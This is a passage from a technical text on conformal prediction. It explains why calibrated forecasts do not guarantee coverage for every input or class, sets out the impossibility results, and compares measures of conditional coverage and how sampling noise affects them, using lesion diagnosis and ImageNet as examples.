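Even when a forecast is fully calibrated, a prediction set based on it can have lower coverage for some patients than for others. Suppose that the photographs with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for nevus, melanoma and keratosis show two kinds of lesion, equally often. The true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3, 0) for kind A and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for kind B. These average to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the forecast is fully calibrated. The set {nevus, melanoma} contains the true diagnosis for 90% of all photographs with this forecast, but for 100% of kind A and 80% of kind B.

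A rule that computes its sets from the forecast alone treats kinds A and B the same, so it can raise coverage for B only by enlarging the sets for both. Adding keratosis to a random half of the sets raises coverage for B to 90% and the average set size from 2 labels to 2.5. A rule that also used the kind as an input could reach 90% for each with about 2.1 labels on average, because kind A would need melanoma in only two thirds of its sets.

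*Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) describes every perfectly calibrated forecast for two classes. Each one divides the inputs into groups and forecasts the true class frequency in each group. If all inputs form one group, the forecast is the overall frequency, and if each input is its own group, the forecast is the true probability for that input. Any choice of groups gives perfect calibration, but input-conditional coverage depends on the choice.

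### Correct probabilities and rare classes

Probabilities that are correct for every input do not guarantee class-conditional coverage. Suppose every input has a true probability of 0.95 for a common class and 0.05 for a rare one. The smallest prediction set that reaches a 90% coverage target then contains only the common class. Coverage is 95% for every input but 0% for the rare class. Randomizing to bring coverage down to exactly 90% replaces some of these sets with empty ones, so coverage of the rare class stays at 0%.

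Including each label independently with probability 0.9 gives 90% coverage for both classes and for every input, with an average of 1.8 labels per set. No rule with a smaller average can cover both classes at 90%. The inputs carry no information about the class, so a rule that includes the rare label in 90% of the rare cases must include it in 90% of all cases. The same holds for the common label, so the sets must average 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 labels.

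Real inputs do carry information, and the question is then which labels are worth including. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, looked for the sets with the highest average class coverage at a given average size. This average, which they call macro-coverage, counts every class equally, however rare it is. They proved that the best sets have the form

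C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ÷ p(y) ≥ t},

where p(y | x) is the true probability of label y for input x, p(y) is the overall frequency of the class, and t is a threshold. To see why, consider what it costs to add label y to the set for input x. Set size grows by one whenever x occurs, which happens with probability p(x). In return, class y gains coverage equal to the share of its cases that have the input x. By Bayes' rule that share is p(x) × p(y | x) ÷ p(y). The gain per added label is therefore the ratio p(y | x) ÷ p(y), and the best policy is to include the labels with the highest ratios. For marginal coverage the gain per label is p(y | x) itself, which is why the LAC score suits that goal.

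The two rules can disagree about the same patient. Suppose 75% of lesions are nevi, 15% are melanomas and 10% are keratoses. For a photograph with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these diagnoses, the ratios are 0.8, 2 and 1, so the most probable diagnosis is the last to enter the set. With t = 0.9 the set is {melanoma, keratosis}, which contains the true label for only 40% of such patients. When set size is limited, achieving good average coverage by class can therefore reduce coverage for individual inputs. In the example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, every ratio is 1, so the ratios don't favor any label.

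In practice, Ding and colleagues estimate both probabilities and use the negative ratio of the estimates as a conformal score. This preserves the marginal guarantee but does not guarantee any level of macro-coverage. They designed the score for problems such as plant identification, where most classes are rare. A user can also multiply the ratio by a weight for each class, for instance to favour melanoma.

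Average coverage over all classes can meet the target even when coverage for one class is poor. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that under exchangeability, coverage is guaranteed for every class if each class has its own threshold, computed only from that class's threshold cases. He tested this method on 4,601 e-mails with a tolerated miss rate of 5%. On average over eight runs, a single threshold missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate messages and 9.1% of spam, while separate thresholds brought both rates close to 5.1%. He recommends keeping at least about 100 cases in the typical category.

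### Better calibration, identical sets

With two classes and the LAC score, temperature scaling can remove a large calibration error without altering a single prediction set. Let m be the margin of a label, meaning its logit minus the logit of the other label. At temperature T the score of the label is

s(x, y) = 1 − f_y(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(m ÷ T)).

For every positive T, this score falls as m rises, so temperature changes the scores but not their order, within or across inputs. The threshold is the k-th smallest score among the true labels of the threshold data, so it comes from the same case (or from cases tied with it) at every temperature. If that case has margin m*, a label enters a set when its score is at most the threshold, which means when m ≥ m*. This condition does not depend on T, so the sets stay the same. If there are fewer than k threshold cases, every set contains both labels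 at every temperature.

Meanwhile the ECE can move a long way. Consider a network that has a confidence of 0.9 on half of its cases and is right on 75% of them. On the other half its confidence is 0.8 and it is right on two thirds, and these figures hold whichever class is on top. Its ECE is

½ × 0.15 + ½ × 0.133 = 0.14.

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, a confidence of 0.75, and odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1, a confidence of 0.67. The ECE is now zero and the forecasts are fully calibrated. With an 80% target and plenty of threshold data, the prediction sets contain only the top class in the more confident half of the cases and both classes in the other half. Their coverage is 75% and 100% respectively, both before and after the correction. The more confident half still falls short of the target, and the only change is that a user can now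 read its 75% coverage from the forecast.

According to *Binary Classification*, a documentation page for the uncertainty-estimation library MAPIE, the informativeness of prediction sets depends on the quality of calibration. For LAC sets with two classes, this is true only of corrections that change the order of the scores. Adding a constant to the logit of one class can change the order, because it shifts all scores of that class relative to the other. It has no effect on the sets if each class has its own threshold, since the order within each class stays the same. With three or more classes, a label's probability depends on several margins, so temperature scaling can reorder the scores of different inputs and change the sets.

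### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

Class-specific thresholds work because every class recurs in the threshold data, whereas an individual photograph does not. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the population. Vovk proved that, in any population, such a method must include each label with probability at least 1 − α at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring. When inputs vary continuously, they all have zero probability of recurring, so with K classes the average set has at least (1 − α) × K labels. For a 90% target, this means 2.7 labels out of 3, or 377 out of 419. In the rare-class example, the inputs were uninformative and the sets needed an average of 1.8 labels out of 2. Under the theorem, the sets must be this large even if the inputs completely determine the label.

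The proof compares two populations that can rarely be told apart from the data. They differ only in a region of the input space with a tiny probability ε, where every lesion in the second population has the same label, say melanoma. The chance that any of n labelled cases falls in this region is at most nε. For 1,000 cases and a region that holds one photograph in ten million, that is one in 10,000. If none does, the two populations produce the same data, and the method outputs the same sets. In the second population, the conditional coverage guarantee requires the method to include melanoma in at least a share 1 − α of the sets for this region. It must therefore do so in the first population too, up to an error of about nε, which goes to zero as the region shrinks. The argument works for any label and around almost any input.

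*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and colleagues) states a version for continuous inputs that holds at every input, not just almost every one. The bound can't be raised because, as Vovk points out, a procedure that outputs all labels with probability 1 − α and none otherwise meets it exactly. For numerical outcomes, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proves a similar result, in which the prediction sets have infinite length.

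The same proof rules out useful guarantees of forecast-conditional and confidence-conditional coverage when the forecasts vary continuously. The only change is to replace the region of inputs with a narrow range of forecasts. A method can still guarantee coverage for each of several ranges of confidence, because cases fall within the same range repeatedly.

Lei and Wasserman apply this approach to inputs by dividing the input space into cells and requiring coverage within each cell, which is possible with finite data. As the data grow, the cells can shrink, and under regularity conditions coverage approaches the target at every input. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes this asymptotic result as very strong. The impossibility theorem concerns guarantees that hold for finite data and every population, so a method may have good coverage for most inputs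 of an ordinary problem without guaranteeing it. The second population in the proof is contrived but perhaps not absurd, since a rare form of melanoma that resembles nothing in the threshold data would have much the same effect.

A weaker goal is coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, showed that this relaxation gains almost nothing. A crude way to meet the goal is to lower the overall miss rate from α to αδ. For example, sets with 99.5% marginal coverage guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. They miss at most 0.5% of the population, which is at most 5% of any such group even if all the misses fall in it.

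For numerical outcomes and continuous inputs, Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better than this in average interval length. The one refinement their bound allows is to use even wider intervals most of the time and empty ones otherwise. Intuitively, an arbitrary group may consist of exactly the patients whose outcomes the sets miss.

Useful guarantees become possible when the family of groups is simple enough. A natural family consists of balls, each containing all patients within some distance of a central point. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every possible subset. For balls in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1. If n labelled cases are available and the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, the crude solution is again essentially the best, under a slightly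 stronger coverage requirement that extends to exchangeable data. If the VC dimension is well below δn ÷ log² n, their method comes close to the best intervals of its type. With 1,000 cases, the negative result for balls applies from 2,001 coordinates, and a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072. Comparing patients by raw pixels would therefore not give useful guarantees, while comparing them by a few clinical variables might.

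### Which promises about probabilities are possible

The same obstacle applies to calibration. Gupta and colleagues analysed calibration for two classes, 0 and 1, with f(x) as the forecast probability of class 1. They compared f(x) with π, the true frequency of class 1 among inputs that receive the same forecast as the new case. The forecast is approximately calibrated if f(x) lies within ε of π with probability at least 1 − α. A confidence interval is a range of probabilities that contains π with probability at least 1 − α, whereas a prediction set contains the label itself with that probability.

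Approximate calibration and confidence intervals are nearly equivalent. If the forecast f(x) is within ε of π, then f(x) ± ε is a confidence interval for π. Conversely, the midpoints of valid intervals are forecasts calibrated to within half the width of the longest interval.

Suppose an algorithm produces confidence intervals for the frequency of class 1 among cases with the same forecast, and these intervals are valid for every population. Gupta and colleagues prove that, when forecasts vary continuously, the intervals must also serve as prediction sets, containing the label, 0 or 1, with a probability of at least 1 − α. Their proof draws a huge list of labelled cases from the population and treats the list as a population of its own. Each forecast occurs only once in the list, so the frequency of class 1 among cases with that forecast is the label of one case, and a valid interval must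 contain it. A small sample from the list almost never repeats a case, so it looks like a sample from the original population, and the intervals must contain the labels there too. Gopalan and colleagues relied on the same scarcity of repeated forecasts to show that full calibration is hard to test.

Now apply this to coin tosses, where every case has a probability of 0.5. The interval contains 0.5 with a probability of at least 1 − α and the label with a probability of at least 1 − α, so it contains both with a probability of at least 1 − 2α. Whenever it does, it is at least 0.5 wide. The average width is therefore at least

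0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α.

At a 90% confidence level this is 0.4, regardless of the amount of data, although the ideal interval would have a width of zero.

Temperature scaling has the same problem because it maps different forecasts to different values, which leaves the groups of inputs with equal forecasts unchanged. If temperature scaling guaranteed an error of at most ε for every population, f(x) ± ε would be a valid interval of width 2ε. At the 90% level, ε must then be at least 0.2. The same limit applies to Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, and to every other one-to-one correction. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that recent calibration methods for neural networks perform well in practice, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee for them.

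Binning does have a guarantee. It sorts the cases into B bins by their forecasts and replaces each forecast with the frequency of class 1 among the threshold cases in its bin. Many cases then share a forecast, and their common frequency is easy to estimate. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the error in every bin is at most

√(2V × ln(3B/α) ÷ N) + 3 × ln(3B/α) ÷ N,

where N is the number of threshold cases in the bin and V is the variance of their labels. With ten bins, α = 0.1 and a frequency near 0.5, the bound is about 0.07 for 1,000 cases per bin and 0.34 for 100. The second figure is nearly useless, although typical errors would be much smaller than this cautious bound. Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of any calibration, including after a method such as temperature scaling.

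Both limits come from never seeing the same condition twice, and in both cases pooling similar cases restores a guarantee. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) reports a related limit for numerical outcomes, where estimating the median for a given input is as hard as predicting the next outcome. Pooling works better for calibration, because a designer can choose how many different forecasts a classifier issues, so binning yields a forecast that is approximately calibrated in the original sense. Dividing patients into cells gives coverage for each cell, which is weaker than coverage for each patient, because the designer has no control over how many different patients there are.

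Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage for any score, even one that takes a different value for every input. Unlike a one-to-one recalibrated classifier, it can provide its guarantee without discarding detail. A hospital could therefore display binned probabilities and still compute its prediction sets from the original scores.

### Guarantees that survive

Marginal coverage of 1 − α limits how many inputs can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* states this limit in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) style of learning theory. For any δ between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs has coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. This follows from Markov's inequality, because if more than a share δ of the inputs had miss rates above α/δ, the average miss rate would exceed α.

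With a 90% target, at least half of the inputs have coverage of 80% or more, and at least three quarters have coverage of 60% or more. If the bound must hold for nine tenths of the inputs, the coverage it guarantees falls to zero. It can't be better for that share, because sets that always cover 90% of the population and never cover the rest satisfy the marginal guarantee. The bound is compatible with the impossibility theorem because it doesn't identify which inputs have poor coverage.

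These figures average over draws of the threshold data. For a single draw, the paper replaces α with α + γ and subtracts exp(−2nγ²) from the probability of success. With n = 1,000 threshold cases and γ = 0.05, the subtracted term is less than 1%.

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, aim for something between the marginal and the input-conditional guarantee. Write r(x) for the probability that the set misses the true label at input x. They consider the requirement

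(E[r(X)^k])^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1, this requirement is marginal coverage. As k grows, high miss rates count for more, and in the limit the requirement becomes input-conditional coverage. In the example where a tenth of the population is never covered, the average miss rate is 0.1, but the value for k = 2 is √0.1 ≈ 0.32, which exceeds the target of 0.1. A higher k also gives a stronger tail bound, since the share of inputs with a miss rate of at least ε is at most (α/ε)^k. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 50% for k = 1, 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

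Ordinary data do not allow a useful guarantee of this kind for r(x) itself when k is 2 or more. Learning the square of a miss rate requires knowing how often two independent outcomes for the same input would both be missed, but the data contain only one outcome per input. Lee and Ren therefore replace the single input with a neighbourhood. Their algorithm draws a random weight function, such as a bump centred on a random point, and assigns two threshold cases to it. It repeats this for all pairs and lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping the weighted share of pairs with two misses, plus a small correction, below α².

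The guarantee applies to the smoothed miss rate, which is an average over the neighbourhood. A wide bump makes it similar to the marginal guarantee. A narrow bump makes it closer to a guarantee for the individual patient, but then few pairs have any weight, and the threshold may have to be very high. The result for k = 2, that 75% of cases have at least 80% coverage, is therefore about neighbourhoods, and a patient who differs from the neighbours can still have much lower coverage.

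A different way to sharpen the Markov bound is to measure how much coverage varies between inputs. *PAC-style Bounds* uses Cantelli's inequality to show that a share of at least 1 − δ of the inputs has a coverage of at least

1 − α − √(v × (1 − δ) ÷ δ),

where v is the variance of coverage across inputs. If v is unknown, one can insert its largest possible value, α(1 − α), but the result is then never more informative than the Markov bound. The gain comes entirely from knowing that v is small. On CIFAR-10, with a 95% target, the paper reports a variance of about 0.007 for standard conformal prediction. Taken at face value, this guarantees about 70% coverage for nine tenths of the images, compared with 50% from the Markov bound.

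That figure depends on an estimate whose error no one can bound without assumptions about the data. The paper estimates coverage at an image from the share of its nearest neighbours whose sets contain the true label. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the sample size, which is about eight for CIFAR-10. Even if every image had exactly 95% coverage, chance would produce a variance of about 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.006, so most of the reported 0.007 may be sampling noise. If so, the bound is too pessimistic, and the noise would also explain why the four conformal methods compared have almost the same variance on these images.

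## Measuring coverage by class, by confidence and by region of the input

Most measures of conditional coverage sort labelled test cases into groups and compare each group's coverage with the target. Differences in coverage between cases within a group average out, which makes the measured miscoverage too small, while chance variation makes it too large. Using smaller groups reduces the first error but increases the second.

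### Coverage by class

Let ĉₖ be the share of test cases from class k whose prediction set contains k, and let K be the number of classes. The most common summary is the average class coverage gap, which *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* uses as its main measure:

average class gap = (1/K) × Σₖ |ĉₖ − (1 − α)|.

The weighted gap replaces 1/K with each class's share of the test cases. Macro-coverage is the plain average of the ĉₖ, and minimum class coverage is the smallest of them.

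Suppose that 75% of lesions are nevi, 15% are melanomas and 10% are keratoses, and that the prediction sets contain the true class for 95% of nevi, 70% of melanomas and 82.5% of keratoses. Marginal coverage is then exactly 90%, which meets a 90% target, but coverage differs widely between classes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average class gap | (5 + 20 + 7.5) ÷ 3 | 10.8 points |
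| Weighted gap | 0.75 × 5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.10 × 7.5 | 7.5 points |
| Macro-coverage | (95 + 70 + 82.5) ÷ 3 | 82.5% |
| Minimum class coverage | lowest of the three | 70% |

The weighted gap can be small even when coverage of a rare class is poor. With a 90% target, a disease that makes up 1% of cases and never appears in a set adds only 0.9 points to it. The average class gap weights all classes equally but doesn't distinguish overcoverage from undercoverage, so a class with 100% coverage counts as 10 points off target. Macro-coverage keeps the direction of the errors, so they can cancel. It is 90% when half of the classes have 100% coverage and the other half have 80%.

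Some measures count only shortfalls in coverage. *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* (2026) reports a weighted gap restricted to under-covered classes, which in the example is 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 points. This is half of the full weighted gap, as is always the case when marginal coverage is exactly on target. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* also reports the share of classes that fall at least 10 points short. This share followed similar trends to the average gap but was noisier, and one method kept it low by producing very large sets.

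An average can hide very poor coverage of one class. With a single threshold for all of ImageNet and a 90% target, the same study measured 89.8% marginal coverage, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. Under LAC, the average class gap was only about 5 points. The minimum class coverage would show the problem with water jugs, but it depends on one class and varies a great deal from sample to sample. As a compromise, *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* averages the absolute gaps of the worst 5% of classes (50 classes on ImageNet and five on CIFAR-100). With a 90% target, no class can be over-covered by more than 10 points, so a larger value indicates under-coverage.

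None of these numbers measures input-conditional coverage. According to *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025), the average class gap is zero when coverage holds for every input, but that claim is not true in general. In the earlier example of a rare class with probability 0.05 at every input, the randomized sets had exactly 90% coverage for every input but never contained the rare class, so their average class gap is about 47 points. The class gap for melanoma can also be zero when coverage fails for some inputs, as it is when the sets always cover typical melanomas but never cover an atypical tenth of them.

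### Coverage by confidence

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage within groups defined by a feature of the input, and dividing a continuous feature into bins. Confidence can serve as the feature. Weighting the bins by size gives

confidence-binned gap = Σ over bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |coverage in bin − (1 − α)|.

This is the ECE formula with coverage in place of accuracy and the constant 1 − α in place of the average confidence. A reliability diagram shows the accuracy of the top class in each confidence bin, and a calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. A coverage plot has the same horizontal axis but shows the share of prediction sets in each bin that contain the true label, and its target is a horizontal line at 1 − α.

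Either plot can show coverage on target while the other does not. For example, there might be three kinds of photograph, and a coverage target of 80%. In the first kind, which makes up 25% of cases, the most, second most and least probable diagnoses have true frequencies of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The frequencies are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the second kind (50% of cases), and 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 in the third (25% of cases).

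Network A predicts these frequencies correctly and uses LAC. At 80% marginal coverage, its prediction sets include every label with a probability of at least 0.4, so the first kind of photograph gets two labels and the others get one. Network B ranks the labels correctly but is overconfident. It uses a separate randomized rule for each confidence level. These rules add the second label in three quarters of cases at the lowest level and in half of cases at the middle level. At the highest level, the network outputs an empty set one time in nine and the top label otherwise.

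| Share of cases | Accuracy | Confidence of A | Coverage of A | Confidence of B | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 90% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 50% | 70% | 0.70 | 70% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 25% | 90% | 0.90 | 90% | 0.95 | 80% |

Network A has an ECE of zero but a confidence-binned coverage gap of 10 points, while Network B has a perfectly flat coverage plot but an ECE of about 0.09. Where a set contains only the top label, coverage equals accuracy, so the reliability diagram and the coverage plot agree. For a calibrated network, these points lie on the diagonal in both plots, so they meet the coverage target only at a confidence of 1 − α.

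Confidence bins don't show differences in coverage between cases of similar confidence. In the earlier example of two kinds of lesion with the same forecast, coverage was 100% for one kind and 80% for the other, but a confidence bin would show only the average of 90%.

### Coverage by set size

A doctor can see how many diagnoses a set contains, so she may want to know whether small sets are as reliable as large ones. In the paper that introduced RAPS, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed the size-stratified coverage violation:

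size violation = largest |coverage in group − (1 − α)| over groups of similar set size.

If the input alone determines the prediction set, it also determines the set's size. Exact coverage conditional on the input then implies exact coverage at every set size, so missing the target at some size is evidence against input-conditional coverage. In a test of APS on 20,000 ImageNet images with a 90% target, sets with at most one label had 88% coverage, while sets with more than 100 labels had 97%. Angelopoulos and colleagues concluded that APS under-covers easy images and over-covers hard ones.

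The measure depends only on the worst group, so a few cases can determine its value. For one setting of RAPS (λ = 0.1), only 22 of the 20,000 images had sets with more than ten labels. Coverage among them was 59%, which alone would produce a violation of 31 percentage points.

Randomized rules cause a different problem, since the input no longer determines the set. For the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the oracle randomizes between one and two labels to meet an 80% target exactly. Its one-label sets have 60% coverage and its two-label sets have 90%, so the size violation is 20 points even though the rule has perfect input-conditional coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues used randomized sets in their experiments, so randomization may account for part of the violations they measured.

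A related approach avoids groups and computes the correlation between coverage and set size. Let Z be 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise, and let |C| be the number of labels in the set. Then

correlation = Cov(Z, |C|) ÷ √(Var(Z) × Var(|C|)).

The correlation between set size and coverage detects only a steady rise or fall in coverage as sets get larger. If sets of one, two and three labels are equally common and have coverages of 85%, 100% and 85%, the correlation is zero. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a more general measure of dependence, can detect such patterns. All size-based measures fail when every set has the same size, because there are no different sizes to compare.

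### Coverage by region of the input

To look for failures among similar inputs, one can divide the test cases into clusters, typically with the k-means algorithm, and average the coverage gaps over clusters instead of classes. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, interpret the weighted version as an estimate of the average absolute gap in input-conditional coverage,

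E[|P(Y ∈ C(X) | X) − (1 − α)|].

The estimate approaches this quantity if coverage varies smoothly with the input and the clusters shrink while the amount of data in each keeps growing. With a fixed number of clusters, the estimate may not be close. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and measures the pointwise gap in simulations by drawing 1,000 outcomes for each input. Real data usually provide only one outcome per input.

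For many photographs the pointwise gap would be uninformative even if one could measure it. As *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* points out, a photograph of a dog always has the label "dog". A rule without randomness therefore covers this input either always or never. If all inputs are like this and marginal coverage is 90%, the average pointwise gap is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

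for every such rule, good or bad. Coverage by cluster is still useful here because it can show whether the misses are concentrated in one part of the input space.

Worst-slab coverage searches for such a part instead of fixing the groups in advance. A slab is the region between two parallel planes, which contains all inputs x with a ≤ v·x ≤ b for some direction v. If v measures age, a slab might contain the patients between 60 and 70, and other directions combine several features. The measure is

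worst-slab coverage = lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the test cases.

In practice, one draws a limited number of random directions. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses this measure alongside class and size measures to look for under-covered regions. The measure can miss a small pocket of failures, because any slab that contains the pocket also contains many well-covered cases. Braun and colleagues add that it does not suit categorical features.

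The main problem is that searching for the worst slab biases the measured coverage downward. Even if every slab has a true coverage of 90%, chance pushes some measured values below 90%, and the search picks the lowest. Braun and colleagues compare this to overfitting. They simulated cases in which coverage was independent of the input and tried 1,000 slabs. Average worst-slab coverage fell further below the target as the number of input dimensions grew. Choosing the slab on one part of the test data and measuring its coverage on the rest removes this bias, although the chosen slab may not be the worst one.

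### How large a gap chance can produce

Chance affects measures of coverage by class in the same way. I calculated the figures below from the binomial distribution, mostly with a normal approximation, and did not take them from the cited papers. They assume prediction sets whose true coverage is exactly 90% for every class.

ImageNet's validation data contain 50 images per class. The standard error of a class's measured coverage is then

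√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) = 0.042,

or 4.2 points. The expected absolute error is about 0.8 times as large, or 3.4 points. A method with perfect coverage in every class would therefore show an average class gap of 3.4 points. The number of classes that reach the target, which *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage* reports, is also sensitive to chance. A class with a true coverage of 90% has a 38% chance of falling below it in a test with 50 images.

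*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* judged 50 images per class too few and aimed to keep at least 250 for testing, which lowers the expected gap from chance to 1.5 points. For ImageNet it drew on the much larger training data. With a single threshold, it measured average class gaps of 5.2 points for LAC and 2.6 for APS. If true class coverages follow a bell curve around the target, real and chance variation add as squares. With 50 images per class, these gaps would then appear as

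√(5.2² + 3.4²) = 6.2 and √(2.6² + 3.4²) = 4.3.

Noise would thus exaggerate both gaps and make a difference of two to one look like three to two.

Sampling noise has a larger effect on measures that select the worst classes. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* set aside a tenth of the validation images to fit the temperature and typically another tenth for the threshold, leaving about 40 ImageNet images per class. The standard error of each class's measured coverage is then 4.7 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest 5% in absolute value average 2.34 standard errors, so the worst 5% of classes would appear to miss the target by about 11 points even if every class's true coverage were exactly on target.

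For ImageNet, the study reports worst-5% gaps of about 14 to 25 points at a 90% target, with and without temperature scaling. Chance alone can't explain gaps this large, but under the same bell-curve assumption, a measured gap of 14 points corresponds to a true gap of between 8 and 9. The study repeated its experiment over 100 random splits, which makes the result more stable but doesn't remove the bias, because each split exaggerates the gap. Comparisons between methods on the same images are more reliable than the absolute figures, since noise inflates the measured gaps of both methods.

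The minimum is the hardest to interpret. With 1,000 classes, 50 images in each and a true coverage of 90% throughout, the lowest measured coverage would be about 74% on average. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) proposes subtracting the shortfall that chance alone would produce:

expected shortfall = L − E[lowest of the measured coverages if every group had true coverage L].

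L is the marginal coverage that the method actually achieved, so a method that misses its overall target isn't penalized again for that miss in every group. For ten groups of 100 cases and L = 90%, the expected minimum group coverage from chance alone is about 85%. An observed minimum of 82% would therefore indicate only about 3 points of unevenness beyond chance.

With very few test cases per class, no correction can recover the information needed to measure minimum class coverage reliably. In *Predicted Class Correction*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) limited the number of ImageNet test images per class and tested whether they could still detect an improvement in this minimum. Their method's gain became indistinguishable from zero somewhere between 75 and 35 images per class. With three images, even an oracle that knew the test labels could not raise the measured minimum. A class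 with 90% coverage has a 0.1³ chance of missing all three of its images, so among 1,000 such classes, one is expected to show zero coverage.

This is normal in data with many rare classes. In the test data that Octadion and colleagues used, the median class had three examples in Pl@ntNet-300K (plant photographs) and two in iNaturalist-2018 (many kinds of organism). If a method fails to improve the minimum class coverage on such data, that is weak evidence against it. Macro-coverage remains usable because errors in different classes cancel in the average. With 1,000 classes and three images in each, its standard error is about half a percentage point.

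### A test with a known answer

Braun and colleagues compared the older measures on artificial data where they knew the true conditional coverage, using 1,500 test cases. The task was to predict a number from eight input features, only one of which affected the spread of the outcomes. One rule gave every case an interval of the same width, which was too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. The other used the true distribution and had exactly 90% coverage at every input.

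| Measure | Equal-width intervals | Correct conditional coverage |
|---|---|---|
| True average absolute gap | 0.098 | 0 |
| Cluster gap | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Lowest coverage of any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 |
| Worst-slab coverage | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| Size-stratified gap | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Correlation with interval size | 0.000 | 0.019 |

The cluster gap barely distinguished the two rules, although one rule's coverage was off by almost 10 points on average. The clustering used all eight features, so most clusters mixed over-covered and under-covered cases. Chance alone would produce a gap of 0.014 in clusters of 300 cases, so the correct rule's gap is probably noise. Weighting the clusters by size did not change either result.

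Worst-slab coverage was too low for both the faulty rule and the correct one, and it remained too low for the correct rule with 50,000 test cases. The size-based measures did not detect the faulty rule because its intervals were all equally wide. Grouping cases by the value of the outcome also wrongly indicated a fault in the correct rule, because even a correct 90% interval misses the most extreme outcomes. Similarly, sets with perfect input-conditional coverage can miss a rare class.

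Seven irrelevant features make the test hard for methods that group inputs by cluster. Grouping by the relevant feature would have worked much better, but with real data we rarely know which feature that is. Braun and colleagues therefore propose training a classifier to predict which prediction sets will miss the true outcome.

The table below gives the approximate number of test cases needed to reduce the expected error from chance to 2 percentage points if true coverage is 90%.

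| Measure | Question it answers | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average class gap | How far from the target is a typical class? | 140 per class |
| Weighted class gap | How far from the target is the class of a typical case? | 140 in each common class |
| Gap over the worst 5% of classes | How large are the errors in the worst classes? | 1,200 per class |
| Minimum class coverage | How poor is coverage in the worst class? | 2,400 per class, for 1,000 classes |
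| Macro-coverage | Is average coverage on target if all classes count equally? | 140 in total, spread evenly, with at least one per class |
| Confidence-binned gap | Does coverage depend on confidence? | 140 per bin |
| Size violation | Are sets of some sizes less reliable than others? | 550 per size group, for five groups |
| Cluster gap | Does coverage differ between groups of similar inputs? | 140 per cluster, and many clusters if the inputs have many dimensions |
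| Worst-slab coverage | Does a large band of inputs have poor coverage? | 140 in the slab, separate from the data used to find it |
| Correlation with set size | Does coverage rise or fall steadily with set size? | 1,600 in total, for an expected chance correlation of 0.02 |

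## Estimating conditional miscoverage and calibration error by the same method

If prediction sets have the same coverage at every input, the input does not help predict whether its set contains the true label. Braun and colleagues base a measure on this fact. For each test case, they record Z = 1 if the set contains the true label and Z = 0 otherwise, then train a second model to predict Z from the input. With a 90% target, they compare this model with a constant prediction of 0.9. If the model predicts Z better than the constant does, coverage at some inputs must differ from 90%. The size of the improvement is the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT).

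The older measures already use a crude version of this idea. For example, measuring coverage by cluster amounts to predicting each case's coverage from its cluster's average.

### Scoring the second model

To compare predictions one needs a loss, which assigns a penalty to each combination of a stated probability and an outcome. A loss is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. The absolute difference |h − Z| between a stated probability h and the outcome is not proper. If the true probability is 0.8, its average is 0.8 − 0.6h, which is lowest at h = 1, so it rewards exaggeration. The squared difference (h − Z)² is proper. If the true probability is p, its average is

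(h − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest at h = p. The second term comes from the randomness of the outcome, and no statement can avoid it.

Let p(x) be the coverage at input x. The average penalty for always stating 1 − α exceeds the average penalty for stating p(X) by

L2-ERT = E[(p(X) − (1 − α))²],

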